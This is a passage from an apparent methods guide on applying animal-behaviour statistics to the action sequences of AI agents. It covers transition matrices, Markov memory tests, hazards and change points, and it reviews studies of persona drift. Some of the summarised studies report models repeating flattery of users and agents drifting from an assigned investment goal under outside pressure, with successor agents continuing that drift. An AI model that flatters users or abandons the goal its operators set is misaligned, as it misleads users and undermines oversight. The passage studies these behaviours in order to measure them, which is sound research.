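where N is the total number of transitions. The denominator is the standard deviation that O would have by chance, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Step after planning | Observed | Expected | Adjusted residual |
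|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Evaluating | 28 | 20 | +2.1 |
| Planning | 2 | 10 | −2.8 |

Executing is by far the most common step after planning, but it's no more common after planning than after other steps. The agent's planning is distinctive because it often leads to evaluating and hardly ever to more planning.

Residuals grow with the amount of data. With ten times as many transitions in the same proportions, the residual for evaluating would be 6.7. An agent with a longer record will therefore seem to have stronger habits, so comparisons between prompts should use the probabilities instead of the residuals. Some residuals will also be large by chance. In a random sequence, about 5 cells in a table of 100 will have residuals outside ±1.96, as will about 106 cells in a table of 2,116.

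Lee and colleagues use permutation tests to avoid mistaking chance transitions between behaviors for real patterns. They recorded 105,325 behaviors as 21 pairs of male mice established which was dominant. They then shuffled each animal's sequence 1,000 times, never placing identical behaviors next to each other, and counted how many shuffled sequences contained a given transition more often than the real one did. They kept a transition only if its median p-value across animals was 0.01 or less and it made up at least 7.5 percent of all transitions in the median animal, a threshold that removes transitions too rare to matter. Shuffling within each animal also prevents one with an unusually long record from determining the result. The same approach works for runs.

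What follows a behavior can also be evidence about its function. In *Mycophagous beetle females do not behave competitively during intrasexual interactions*, Mitchem, Formica and colleagues (2022) classify a beetle's act as aggressive if it usually ends the encounter, which avoids judging the act by how it looks. Chasing a partner and flipping it over met this definition in an earlier study of males, but not among females. The evidence from females is limited, though, because chases made up only 3.5 percent of the physical behaviors they initiated and flips 1.1 percent, too few to establish what usually follows. For agents, the same approach could distinguish tests that lead to further edits from tests run just before submitting whatever they have.

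### Transition entropy

Transition entropy measures how unpredictable the next behavior is when the current one is known. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that behavior j follows behavior i, the entropy of row i is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂ Pᵢⱼ,

and the transition entropy of the whole matrix is the average of these values, weighted by how often each behavior is the current one.

In the planning example, the entropy of the next step is 1.16 bits across the whole record and 0.99 bits after planning. The average reduction across all rows is the mutual information between one step and the next, which is zero if order is random. Multiplying it by 2N ln 2 gives the G² statistic, which Lee and colleagues use to test whether a whole matrix departs from chance. When repeats are excluded, the baseline has to allow for the structural zeros.

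Two agents can have identical time budgets and very different transition entropies. If an agent repeatedly reads, edits and tests in that order, it spends a third of its steps on each behavior and its transition entropy is 0. If it instead chooses among the three at random with equal probability at each step, its expected time budget is the same but its transition entropy is 1.58 bits. As with diversity, a low value may indicate an efficient routine or an agent stuck in a loop.

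Small samples make transition entropy look too low. A behavior with only one recorded transition has a row entropy of 0, however varied the agent's next steps usually are. The average shortfall in a row with n transitions and K possible next steps is roughly (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits if none of the steps is very rare. This is 0.06 bits for 10 possible steps and 100 transitions, but 0.65 bits for 46 steps and 50 transitions, which is enough to make an erratic agent look methodical.

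Transition entropy also ignores direction. An agent that always reads, edits and then tests has the same value as one that always tests, edits and then reads. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, propose measuring irreversibility, or how different a sequence would look if someone played it backward. The simplest version subtracts the number of transitions from j to i from the number from i to j. A summary for the whole matrix is

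Σ fᵢⱼ log₂(fᵢⱼ / fⱼᵢ),

where fᵢⱼ is the share of all transitions that go from i to j. An agent that moves forward around a three-step cycle 80 percent of the time and backward 20 percent of the time scores 1.2 bits per step. The score is 0 if both directions are equally common, and infinite if some transition never occurs in reverse, so it needs smoothing or a good deal of data. In a model of mouse behavior with five internal states, Vastola and Rajan found irreversibility in all five. It was about twice as high during social engagement as in the others.

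### Testing for longer memory

In a first-order Markov chain, the next behavior depends only on the current one. This is not strictly true of agents built on language models, because the language model processes its whole context at every step. The practical question is whether earlier steps help predict the next label once the current label is known.

Suppose an agent repeats the cycle read, test, edit, test, testing first to reproduce a fault and then to check the repair. A first-order matrix gives reading and editing equal probability after a test. A second-order chain, which uses the last two steps, predicts the next step perfectly because the agent always edits after reading and testing, and always reads after editing and testing. Transition entropy therefore falls from 0.5 bits to 0.

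Extra memory always improves the fit to existing data, so researchers need to penalize it. The Akaike information criterion is

AIC = 2k − 2ℓ,

where k is the number of probabilities the model has to estimate and ℓ is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed sequence. The model with the lower AIC is preferable. With K behaviors, a first-order chain has K(K − 1) free probabilities and a second-order chain has K²(K − 1). For the agent above, these are 6 and 18. In 400 transitions, about 200 start from a test, and the first-order chain gives each of them a probability of one half. The second-order chain therefore lowers −2ℓ by 2 × 200 × ln 2, or about 277, at a penalty of only 24, and wins easily.

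With only 20 transitions from the same agent, the improvement is about 14, and AIC favors the first-order chain. A result favoring one step of memory may therefore mean only that the sample is small. With 46 behaviors, the penalty for a second step means that AIC could not favor the second-order chain with fewer than about 24,000 transitions, even if that chain predicted every behavior correctly and the first-order chain did no better than guessing.

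*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, released in April 2026, uses this test as part of a method called TraceToChain. The method groups an agent's steps into states, estimates the probabilities of moving between them, and adds success and failure as states that a run can't leave. If the chain is valid, it can predict results for untested run lengths. For example, if each step has a 10 percent chance of ending the run in success and a 5 percent chance of ending it in failure, the agent will eventually succeed in two thirds of runs, and within ten steps in 54 percent.

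Such predictions depend on the Markov assumption, so the method checks the chain with both the AIC comparison and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the predicted distribution of times to success with the real one. The combined check correctly accepted all 30 datasets simulated from a first-order chain. AIC also rejected all 15 datasets simulated from a second-order chain, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of them. A model can therefore predict when runs succeed and still be wrong about the order of steps within them.

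Both sets of data were simulated. The method also accepted chains based on seven agent frameworks, but it tested them on records simulated from those same chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges that these results don't show whether real agents' records are Markov, so researchers need to run the AIC comparison on their own data.

### Long memory in fruit flies

Animal studies suggest that longer memory will be common. Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz (2016), in *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior*, tracked every stereotyped behavior of fruit flies moving in a shallow arena. According to the review *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior*, this line of work identified about a hundred recurring actions and looked for the groupings that best predicted what a fly would do next, from 50 milliseconds to minutes ahead. Berman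 and colleagues found several time scales at once and a hierarchy of behaviors, which they interpreted as signs of underlying programs and changing internal states. A later study of fly grooming, *Drosophila melanogaster grooming possesses syntax with distinct rules at different temporal scales*, notes that Berman and colleagues had found long dependencies that their Markov models could not capture. Alba, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring a strongly non–Markovian animal behavior*, describe the flies' sequences as "strongly non-Markovian".

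Transition matrices at longer lags can reveal such memory. In the fly aging study, the matrix at lag τ gives the probability of each behavior τ transitions after another. In a first-order chain, this matrix equals the one-step matrix multiplied by itself τ times. For the agent that alternates between reading and editing and switches at 5 percent of steps, a first-order chain predicts a probability of ½(1 + 0.9¹⁰), or 0.67, that it will be doing the same thing ten steps later. If the observed figure is 0.85, the correlation between steps lasts longer than the chain predicts. This may reflect real memory, but labeling errors or pooling stretches of a run in which the agent had different habits can produce the same pattern.

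Vastola and Rajan regard a failed Markov test as a sign that the model's list of states is incomplete. They point to recent studies of worms, young zebrafish and mice in which Markov models fit well after researchers added hidden internal states. With agents, some of the missing states can be found in the log. For example, in the cycle of reading, testing, editing and testing, splitting "test" into "test before a change" and "test after a change" makes the next step depend only on the current one.

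### Methods for longer sequences

If better labels don't solve the problem, there are several ways to include more of the past. They differ greatly in how many probabilities a researcher has to estimate:

| Method | 10 behaviors | 46 behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| First-order chain | 90 | 2,070 |
| Second-order chain | 900 | 95,220 |
| Separate matrices for five lags | 450 | 10,350 |
| Three hidden states, each with its own matrix | 276 | 6,216 |

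A second-order chain is the most direct extension, but it's practical only with few behaviors and long records.

Lag analysis examines pairs of behaviors some distance apart and ignores what happens between them. Casarrubea and colleagues distinguish two forms. One counts steps, for example to find what an agent does three steps after an edit. The other compares the period before a chosen behavior with an equal period after it. If tests are much more frequent in the five minutes after an edit than in the five minutes before, the edits probably prompt them, because a general tendency to test often would raise both figures. Lag analysis can also detect links that a one-step matrix misses. For example, if an agent always takes a note between editing and testing, the matrix will show no transitions from editing to testing.

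T-pattern analysis searches for behaviors separated by a fairly constant time, however many other events come between them. For each pair of behaviors, an algorithm looks for an interval within which the second follows the first more often than expected by chance. If it finds one, it treats the pair as a single new event and looks for further behaviors that regularly follow it. It can build (A B), then ((A B) C), and so on until it finds no more patterns. Researchers can report how many different patterns there are, how many events each contains and how often each recurs.

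The time between actions in an agent's log depends partly on how busy the model provider's servers were and how long a test suite took, so counting steps is often better than counting seconds. The harness may also create regular timing. On the island, a search for T-patterns would find memory edits about an hour apart because of the hourly reminders. Some patterns may also appear by chance because the search covers so many possible pairs and intervals, so it's worth running the same search on shuffled records to estimate how many.

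Hierarchical clustering groups behaviors that often lead to each other. Casarrubea and colleagues measure the closeness of behaviors A and B as

S = 50 × (α/a + α/b + β/a + β/b),

where a and b are the numbers of times each behavior occurs, α is the number of transitions from A to B, and β the number from B to A. If an agent edits 40 times and tests 50 times, with 30 transitions from editing to testing and 10 back, S is 90. Two behaviors that only ever alternate score about 200. The method joins the closest behaviors first and then links the resulting groups into a tree. In rats on a hot plate, it produced three clusters: sniffing, direct responses to pain, and attempts to escape. Swapping α and β doesn't change S, so the tree contains no information about direction. Like the matrix it comes from, it also describes the whole record at once and can't show when anything happened.

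Hidden-state models assume that an agent moves between a few unobserved modes, each with its own transition matrix. An agent might mostly search and read in one mode and edit and test in another. A mode can last for hundreds of steps, so the model captures long-range dependence between behaviors with far fewer probabilities than a second-order chain. But the modes are statistical constructs, so calling one "investigation" raises the same problem as naming a behavior after its purpose.

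### Carryover between turns of a conversation

Most of these methods have barely been tried on language models, but two studies from 2026 used simple transition matrices. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, March 2026) examined whether a model that makes an error, refuses a request or flatters the user is more likely to do so again in its next answer. The study tested three open models on six sets of questions, with 100 conversations for each combination of model and question set. In the flattery questions, users suggested an answer with misplaced confidence or doubt, and the model could agree with them or correct them.

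Each matrix has two states, behavior present and behavior absent. Simhi and colleagues added the two probabilities of staying in the same state to get the trace. If the previous answer has no effect on the next one, the trace is exactly 1, however common the behavior is. The average trace was 1.31, and it fell to about 1.06 when they shuffled the questions so that successive ones had unrelated topics.

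| Behavior (two question sets each) | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Same question, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57, 1.59 | 1.09, 1.04 | 1.17, 1.05 |
| Flattery | 1.33, 1.14 | 1.12, 1.06 | 1.20, 1.13 |
| Factual error | 1.13, 1.12 | 1.00, 1.01 | 1.03, 1.03 |

Simhi and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that carryover needs a coherent conversation. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that similar questions tend to get similar answers, even from a model with no memory. If a model refuses 90 percent of questions on one topic and 10 percent on another, and each conversation keeps to one topic, the trace is 1.64 without any carryover.

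The last column of the table addresses this problem. Simhi and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same question after a turn with the behavior and after a turn without it. Adding up the probabilities they report gives traces between 1.03 and 1.20, averaging 1.10. The model's previous answer seems to matter, but much less than the headline figure implies. The comparison is rough because it involves one model and a smaller pool of questions.

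The study also illustrates the difference between common and surprising transitions. On one set of factual questions, 74 percent of answers that followed an error were also wrong, which Simhi and colleagues describe as errors reinforcing later errors. But 62 percent of answers that followed a correct answer were wrong too. The model generally did badly on these questions, and its error rate was 12 percentage points higher after an error.

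The previous turn had the strongest effect, but the turns two and three back also had some influence, so a first-order chain misses some of the dependence on earlier turns. Two closed models gave similar results, with traces for errors and flattery ranging from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. All of these conversations were artificial sequences of standalone questions rather than natural follow-ups, and the models used no tools. The results therefore don't measure how strongly an agent's steps depend on one another during a real task.

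### A changed transition in a medical agent

In *EATS*, a study from November, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) report a change in the order of an agent's actions. Their agent interprets chest X-rays with six specialized tools. They gave it a memory of past cases that recorded which tools had been useful, then compared its behavior with and without the memory on the same 2,500 cases, using the same system prompt.

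The transition matrix changed most in the row for the question-answering tool. With the memory, the agent followed a call to this tool with a call to the image classifier 16 percent of the time, down from 29 percent without it. Instead, it more often asked the question-answering tool another question (18 percent of the time, up from 5 percent). Every other transition probability changed by less than 5 percentage points. Total use of the classifier fell only from 2.54 to 2.40 calls per case, so a time budget would have shown little of the change. A matrix without repeats would have left out the increase in follow-up questions.

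Li and colleagues conclude that the agent stopped checking answers by routine and began to query a reliable tool in more depth. The matrix is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because a repeated call could also mean that the first answer was useless. Their quality scores offer some support, although the agent's own model assigned them. In cases where both versions of the agent used the question-answering tool, the average score for calls to that tool rose from 0.446 to 0.570 on a scale from −1 to 1.

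It's also unclear how much of the shift the memory caused. Only 33 percent of cases were similar enough to a past case for the agent to retrieve a memory. If calls to the question-answering tool were spread evenly across cases, the probability of switching to the classifier could have fallen only from 0.29 to about 0.19, even if the agent never switched after retrieving a memory. The probability fell to 0.16, so either the calls were concentrated in the cases with a memory, or part of the drop is ordinary variation between runs. Running the agent twice without the memory and comparing the two matrices would show the size of that variation.

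## Measuring change within a long run

A time budget or transition matrix for a whole run is an average. A longer run gives the agent more time to change its habits, and if it does, the average may not describe any part of the run.

### Two errors from pooling

Suppose Agent A explores in 80 percent of its steps in the first half of a run and 20 percent in the second. Within each half, its steps are independent, so exploring at one step does not change the chance of exploring at the next. Agent B explores in 50 percent of its steps throughout, also independently.

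| | Agent A, first half | Agent A, second half | Agent A, whole run | Agent B, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent exploring | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Exploring steps followed by exploring | 80% | 20% | 68% | 50% |

The two agents have the same time budget over the whole run, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their budgets is zero. But the divergence between the first and second halves of Agent A's run is 0.28 bits.

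Pooling also distorts measures of the order of behaviors. Four fifths of Agent A's exploring steps happen in the first half, where another exploring step follows 80 percent of the time. The other fifth happen in the second half, where another follows 20 percent of the time. The pooled figure is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Shuffling the whole run to estimate chance would give about 50 percent, so exploring would seem to encourage more exploring, although it has no such effect in either half.

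Comparing steps that are further apart can reveal the mistake. If Agent A followed a first-order chain with the pooled probabilities, its chance of exploring again would fall to about 56 percent after two steps and 50 percent after five. Instead, it stays near 68 percent after two, five or twenty steps, because nearly all pairs of steps that far apart fall within the same half. Shuffling the steps only within each half also gives 68 percent, so the change in shares between the halves explains the whole effect.

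### Windows and positions

The simplest remedy is to divide the run into windows and calculate a time budget for each. Shorter windows locate a change more precisely but give noisier estimates. With 50 independent steps per window, a share of 50 percent has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Noise affects divergences between windows more. With ten behaviors and 50 steps in each window, chance alone produces a divergence of about 0.065 bits, almost as much as the real divergence of 0.073 bits between Agents A and B in the first half.

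Runs differ in length, so researchers must also decide how to line them up. If they align runs by step number, only the long runs contribute to the later windows. Suppose five runs end at step 100 and spend 10 percent of their steps on tests, while five others continue to step 200 and spend 30 percent. The average share of steps spent on tests rises from 20 to 30 percent after step 100, although no run's share has changed.

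*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) avoids this by rescaling each run to percentage progress. In the first fifth of one repair agent's runs, proposing fixes and running tests already made up half of the actions. But rescaling puts step 30 of a short run beside step 300 of a long one, which blurs anything that happens at a fixed point, such as the agent running out of context.

A compact alternative is the average position of each behavior in the run, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end. Exploring has an average position of 0.35 for Agent A and 0.50 for Agent B.

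The end of a run can be especially informative. Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of a model in Claude Code from its low to its extra-high setting, which added 23 actions per run. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its workspace after writing rose from 13 to 67 percent, but the number of unproductive actions at the end of a run hardly changed. A time budget would not show either result. The agent ran tests about as often as before (5.4 times per run, compared with 4.7 at the low setting), so testing took up a smaller share of a longer run. Counts are therefore worth reporting alongside shares.

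Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, used one-minute windows to check whether game characters keep to their personas. Eight characters, two for each of four very different personas, spent 30 minutes in a game world. For each persona, Hong recorded the most common kind of activity in every minute. For one persona, this was resting in all 30 minutes. For another, it was working in 17 minutes, and for a third, which moved among five kinds of activity, it was socializing in 15. The fourth persona split its time between socializing and working, and its leading activity was the most common in 47 percent of the minutes.

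The characters took these actions spontaneously rather than in answer to questions. But a minute containing 40 percent work and 60 percent other activities can count entirely as work. Each character made between 119 and 291 decisions, and an ethogram applied to every decision would record the other activities and show the order in which they all occurred. The totals also combine the whole half hour, so they don't show whether 17 minutes of work were spread out or all came at the beginning. Hong's minute-by-minute chart is better evidence of persistence.

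The result is weak evidence about agents built on language models. A small policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled the characters. It received a numerical encoding of the persona and had no memory, so nothing could accumulate and override the persona.

### Steps, tokens or hours

Steps are usually the best unit for measuring bouts and transitions, as long as the agents being compared do similar amounts of work per step.

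Tokens, the pieces of text that models process, are a better unit than steps for studying the effects of a long context, because one command that prints an enormous log can fill as much of the context as fifty short steps.

Measuring in hours makes sense when something outside the agent runs on a clock, such as a deadline or the hourly resets on the island. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild programs from scratch, sets limits of six hours and 1,000 turns. Of 1,800 runs, 1.9 percent ran out of time, but only one reached the turn limit. A researcher looking for rushed behavior near the limit should therefore plot these runs against hours. Turns are more useful for seeing how the models organize their work. GPT-5.4 took almost all its actions in the first 30 turns, while Claude models kept examining the original program as they wrote.

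The easiest solution is to keep all three measures for every step and check whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

### How bouts end

An average bout length can hide as much as an average time budget. A mean of five steps could come from bouts that all last about five steps, or from many single steps and a few very long bouts. The hazard function shows the difference. It gives the probability that a bout ends at each age:

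h(t) = (number of bouts that last exactly t steps) / (number that last at least t steps).

If 60 testing bouts last at least three steps and 15 of them end at the third, the hazard at step three, h(3), is 0.25. In a first-order Markov chain, the hazard is the same at every step of a bout. A rising hazard suggests that the behavior has a natural length. A falling hazard means that the longer the agent has been doing something, the less likely it is to stop, as when it gets stuck repeating a failing command.

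In *Behavioral sequences across multiple animal species in the wild*, Minasandra, Grout and colleagues (2025) calculated hazards for 15 meerkats, nine coatis and five hyenas wearing motion-sensing collars. Hazards fell for every behavior they could measure in every animal, although they had expected many to rise as an animal met its needs. As a control, they generated 30 artificial sequences per animal that kept only the one-step transition probabilities, and the hazards in those sequences were flat.

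They offer two explanations. A behavior may reinforce itself, or conditions may vary, so that bouts recorded together belong to different situations. Agent A illustrates the second explanation. Its exploring bouts end with probability 0.2 at each step in the first half and 0.8 in the second, and each half contains the same number of bouts.

| Age of bout in steps | Hazard, first half | Hazard, second half | Hazard, whole run |
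|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The pooled hazard falls because most bouts from the second half of the run end immediately, so the bouts that remain are mainly from the first half. Before concluding that an agent's behavior reinforces itself, a researcher should calculate hazards separately for different parts of the run.

Labeling errors can mislead here too. In simulations by Minasandra and colleagues, moderate error rates made memoryless behavior appear to have an excess of very long bouts, because errors split long bouts more often than short ones.

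Behaviors recorded as momentary events need a rule for deciding which events belong to the same bout. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, a study of cichlid fish, derived this rule from its data. For about ten seconds after digging, a fish was likely to dig again, so the study counted digs closer together than that as one bout. The same method could show whether to count one bout of testing or two when an agent writes a short note between two tests.

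### Change points and changing matrices

Fixed windows may straddle a change. Change-point detection instead tries every possible split and asks how much better two time budgets fit the record than one. For a segment with n steps, of which nᵢ show behavior i, the log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σ nᵢ ln(nᵢ / n).

The score for a split after step k is

G(k) = 2[ℓ(before) + ℓ(after) − ℓ(whole run)].

If Agent A explores in 40 of the first 50 steps of a 100-step run and in 10 of the last 50, G(50) is 38.5. Dividing by 2n ln 2, with n = 100, gives the divergence between the two halves, 0.28 bits. The search therefore compares segments of a run using the same divergence as a comparison of two prompts, weighted by the segments' lengths.

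With two behaviors and a split chosen in advance, G exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5 percent of the time. The highest G among 99 splits exceeds 3.84 far more often. To find a suitable threshold, the researcher can shuffle the record many times and note the highest G in each shuffled version. Shuffling blocks longer than a typical bout is better than shuffling single steps, because a few long bouts can look like a lasting change. After finding a split, the researcher can search each part for another.

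This method always describes a change as sudden. If an agent slowly explores less, the search will still pick a step somewhere in the middle. A comparison by AIC with a second model, in which the share changes steadily with time, can show which description is better. Comparing runs can also suggest what caused the changes. If they come at the same number of tokens in every run, the harness is a likely cause, whereas changes that follow the first passing test probably reflect the task.

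Once the segments are known, each can have its own transition matrix. Both of Agent A's matrices would correctly show no dependence between steps. But each matrix needs its own data, so a few segments are more practical than many windows. Another option is to estimate the matrix at a given moment from the whole run, giving more weight to transitions near that moment.

### Drift or progress

A change in behavior is not necessarily drift. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents write tests from a specification. They mostly read and search in their first few steps, then mostly write files and run commands. They read less later because they have finished reading, but someone who knew only the time budgets might mistake this for a reduced tendency to explore.

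One way to allow for progress is to compare the same stage of different tasks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the turns of bug-fixing agents into locating the relevant code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix, and other activity. These stages are convenient, but they depend on the agent's own actions, so an agent that stops testing its fixes has no verification stage to compare. For studying drift, defining stages by events is safer, such as the arrival of a new task or the first change to the code. The researcher can then compare how often a test follows the first change in the second task and in the twentieth. The order of tasks should vary between runs so that the later ones aren't always harder.

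Control runs without the persona help show whether a change in behavior during a run comes from the persona losing its effect. Suppose an agent with a careful persona tests 60 percent of its changes early in a run and 40 percent late in it. If an agent without the persona tests 40 percent at both points, the persona's effect has disappeared. If the control instead falls from 40 to 20 percent, the persona still adds 20 points, and something else has made both agents less careful. Comparing similar tasks can help show whether a change in the work was the cause.

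### Questions put to copies of an agent

Another approach is to ask the same questions at several points in a run. Asking the working agent would change its context, so Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) question copies of the agent in *CONTEXTECHO*. They stop the run at a chosen step, copy the context, ask the copy one question and then discard it.

Their questions test whether a model keeps the reserved manner of an ordinary assistant, for example by asking what its favorite programming language is or whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). As a control, the tested model also answers the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The difference between the two ratings measures drift.

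In the main comparison, 23 models answered questions after parts of one 9,643-step coding session. Of these, 22 were tested at 12 positions and one at a single position. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 models. Factual questions, such as 7 times 8, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested. Claude had produced the session, so most models were reacting to another model's work.

A finer series of tests shows when the gap appeared in four Claude models. Each figure compares 25 answers given after the real session with 25 given after filler, and most of the figures have a margin of error of about 0.4.

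| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Any gap that appeared did so within 25 steps and grew little afterwards. Ding and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions from 29 donors. The gap was already present a tenth of the way through and later shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had about the same effect as the real one. The result looks more like a quick response to being in the middle of coding work than gradual drift.

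The size of the effect is also uncertain. Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.17 according to the main judge, but five judges gave averages from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted most.

These are answers to probes, not spontaneous behavior. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), another persona study, cites earlier findings that models can answer direct questions in character while the character fades from their unprompted conversation. The reverse could also happen, since a coding agent that admits to loving Python may work exactly as before. An ethogram applied to the original sessions would show whether the agent's reading, editing and testing also changed. It couldn't show this for the other models, which answered questions but did none of the work.

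Leins and colleagues rated spontaneous conversation instead. Models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and four judges scored 18 symptoms after every four turns. Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35 to 38 percent compared with conversations with no intervention. Telling the model which symptoms had become too weak or too strong reduced it by 87 percent. Those tailored instructions required separate symptom scores, because a single drift score wouldn't show which symptoms to correct. But the instructions differed from the persona in wording as well as content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the separate scores.

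### Context limits, compaction and memory

A model can process only a limited amount of text in one call. When a long run approaches this limit, the harness has to leave something out. It may drop old tool results, or compact the context by replacing earlier messages with a summary. Many harnesses also let the agent keep notes in memory files, which remain available after earlier messages are removed from the context.

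Compaction can change an agent's behavior simply by removing information from its context. An agent that has lost the contents of a file may open it again, so reading increases for a while. A persona that the agent read from a file may disappear if the summary omits it, whereas one in the system prompt normally survives because the harness sends that prompt with every call. Researchers don't have to search for a change point, since the log records each compaction. They can compare the 50 steps before a compaction with the 50 after, and do the same around randomly chosen points as a control.

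Ding and colleagues made such a comparison with their questions. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, within the ±0.08 margin they had set in advance as negligible. Compaction therefore neither restored the assistant's manner nor eroded it further. An ethogram could show whether the agents reread files or repeated tests afterwards.

Memory files can make a change in an agent's behavior last across sessions. When an agent on the island recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, every later session could begin with that false belief. Over a long run, the belief's effect on behavior could look like a stable preference.

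*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a memory file that contains the persona itself. It places 25 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a desert world with scarce water. Each agent has a fixed description of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, plus a copy it may edit. When an agent's new memories reach a set level of importance, the harness shows it both versions and prompts it to say whether it has changed. The edited version then appears in the prompt for each later decision.

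In nine runs of up to 300 time steps, agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group (27) concerned self-deception, such as a promise not to "rationalize inaction as strategy." Three further runs of 40 time steps varied the level of importance needed to trigger reflection. Five of the 25 agents revised their descriptions at the lowest level, two at the middle level, and one at the highest level. How often identities change therefore depends partly on how often the harness triggers reflection.

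These revisions are closer to answers to a probe than to spontaneous behavior, because agents make them only when the harness prompts them to. Ng and colleagues state that they measure self-description, not conduct. They have also not yet run a control without personas, so the moral language may be Claude's usual style. Early deaths are another complication, because those agents never get to revise.

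An ethogram would be easy to add because the world allows only eight actions, including waiting, trading and attacking, and the log records each one an agent takes. Researchers could check whether an agent that promises to stop being inactive waits less afterwards than agents in similar conditions that made no such promise.

### Other models in the context

An agent's context may also contain another model's actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tests how these actions affect an agent in a simulated investment fund. The agent has a system prompt instructing it to maximize profit, but it receives messages pressing it to favor the environment. A drift score from 0 to 1 rises as the agent puts more of the fund's money into stocks that conflict with its assigned goal. Each experiment uses ten random seeds.

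Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted noticeably from its assigned goal. The other models then ran for ten steps after taking over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a simulated emergency room, where runs lasted 45 steps and agents had to rank insured patients first, most models recovered after taking over.

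The scores come from the agents' own decisions, so they measure spontaneous behavior under pressure. But a score based on holdings combines what the agent does now with what an earlier agent did. In one version of the experiment, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. An ethogram with separate categories for buying, selling and holding would distinguish these models from one that kept buying the wrong stocks.

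In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with copies of themselves or with other models. They turned each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then compared the final messages. When models debated copies of themselves, each model's final messages formed a distinct group. The groups also appeared when both speakers had neutral roles, and in repeated runs with different random seeds.

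When different models debated, their final messages were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27 percent of the way toward its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same.

The message comparisons and trait ratings describe spontaneous text, while the models' positions on each topic are answers to a questionnaire given after every turn. Ko and Geiping call the groups of final messages "attractor-like", which implies that conversations settle there. But comparing final messages can't show whether a conversation had settled by turn 20 or was still changing. Researchers could test this by using an ethogram of speech acts, such as conceding, rebutting, praising and commenting on the conversation, to compare turns 11 to 15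 with turns 16 to 20. If the share of each act and the transitions between acts stayed the same, the conversation had probably settled. If the shares stayed the same but the transitions didn't, the models might still be changing how they responded to each other.

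## Designing a comparison of system prompts and personas

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a careful persona and finds that the agent now runs more tests. The persona may be the reason, but the difference could also come from its wording, the longer prompt, a model update, or ordinary variation between runs. Before the first run, the developer has to do most of the work needed to tell these explanations apart.

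### Ruling out other explanations

All runs should start from the same state, with the same files, memory, tools, harness version and model settings. The model itself is the hardest thing to hold constant. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) ran a society of fifty agents ten times on an open-weight model, with the exact weights and serving software fixed before the first run. The study rejected OpenAI's GPT models partly because a company can update a model behind an API without changing its name. Researchers who need such a model can alternate between prompts from run to run, so that an update affects both about equally.

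Runs from the same state still differ because a language model's output is partly random. Researchers need repeated runs under each prompt to measure that variation.

A careful persona can be worded in many ways, such as "You are a careful engineer" or "You check your work before you call it finished." If a researcher tests only one wording, the effect may come from that wording rather than from carefulness. Testing several paraphrases of each prompt lets the researcher distinguish the two.

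Adding text to a prompt may change what an agent does, whatever the text says. The comparison therefore needs a neutral prompt with the same number of tokens as the prompt being tested, such as a description of the company's offices. This prompt serves the same purpose as the filler text in Ding and colleagues' study. No text is perfectly neutral, so several neutral prompts are safer than one. Additional runs with no added text show whether length itself has an effect.

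The persona should also leave out the behavior that the researcher plans to measure. If it includes "run the tests after every change", more testing shows only that the agent follows instructions. The persona file on the simulated island has this problem because it describes the agent as always wanting to observe its environment. An agent that looked around more with the file than without it might just be following that description.

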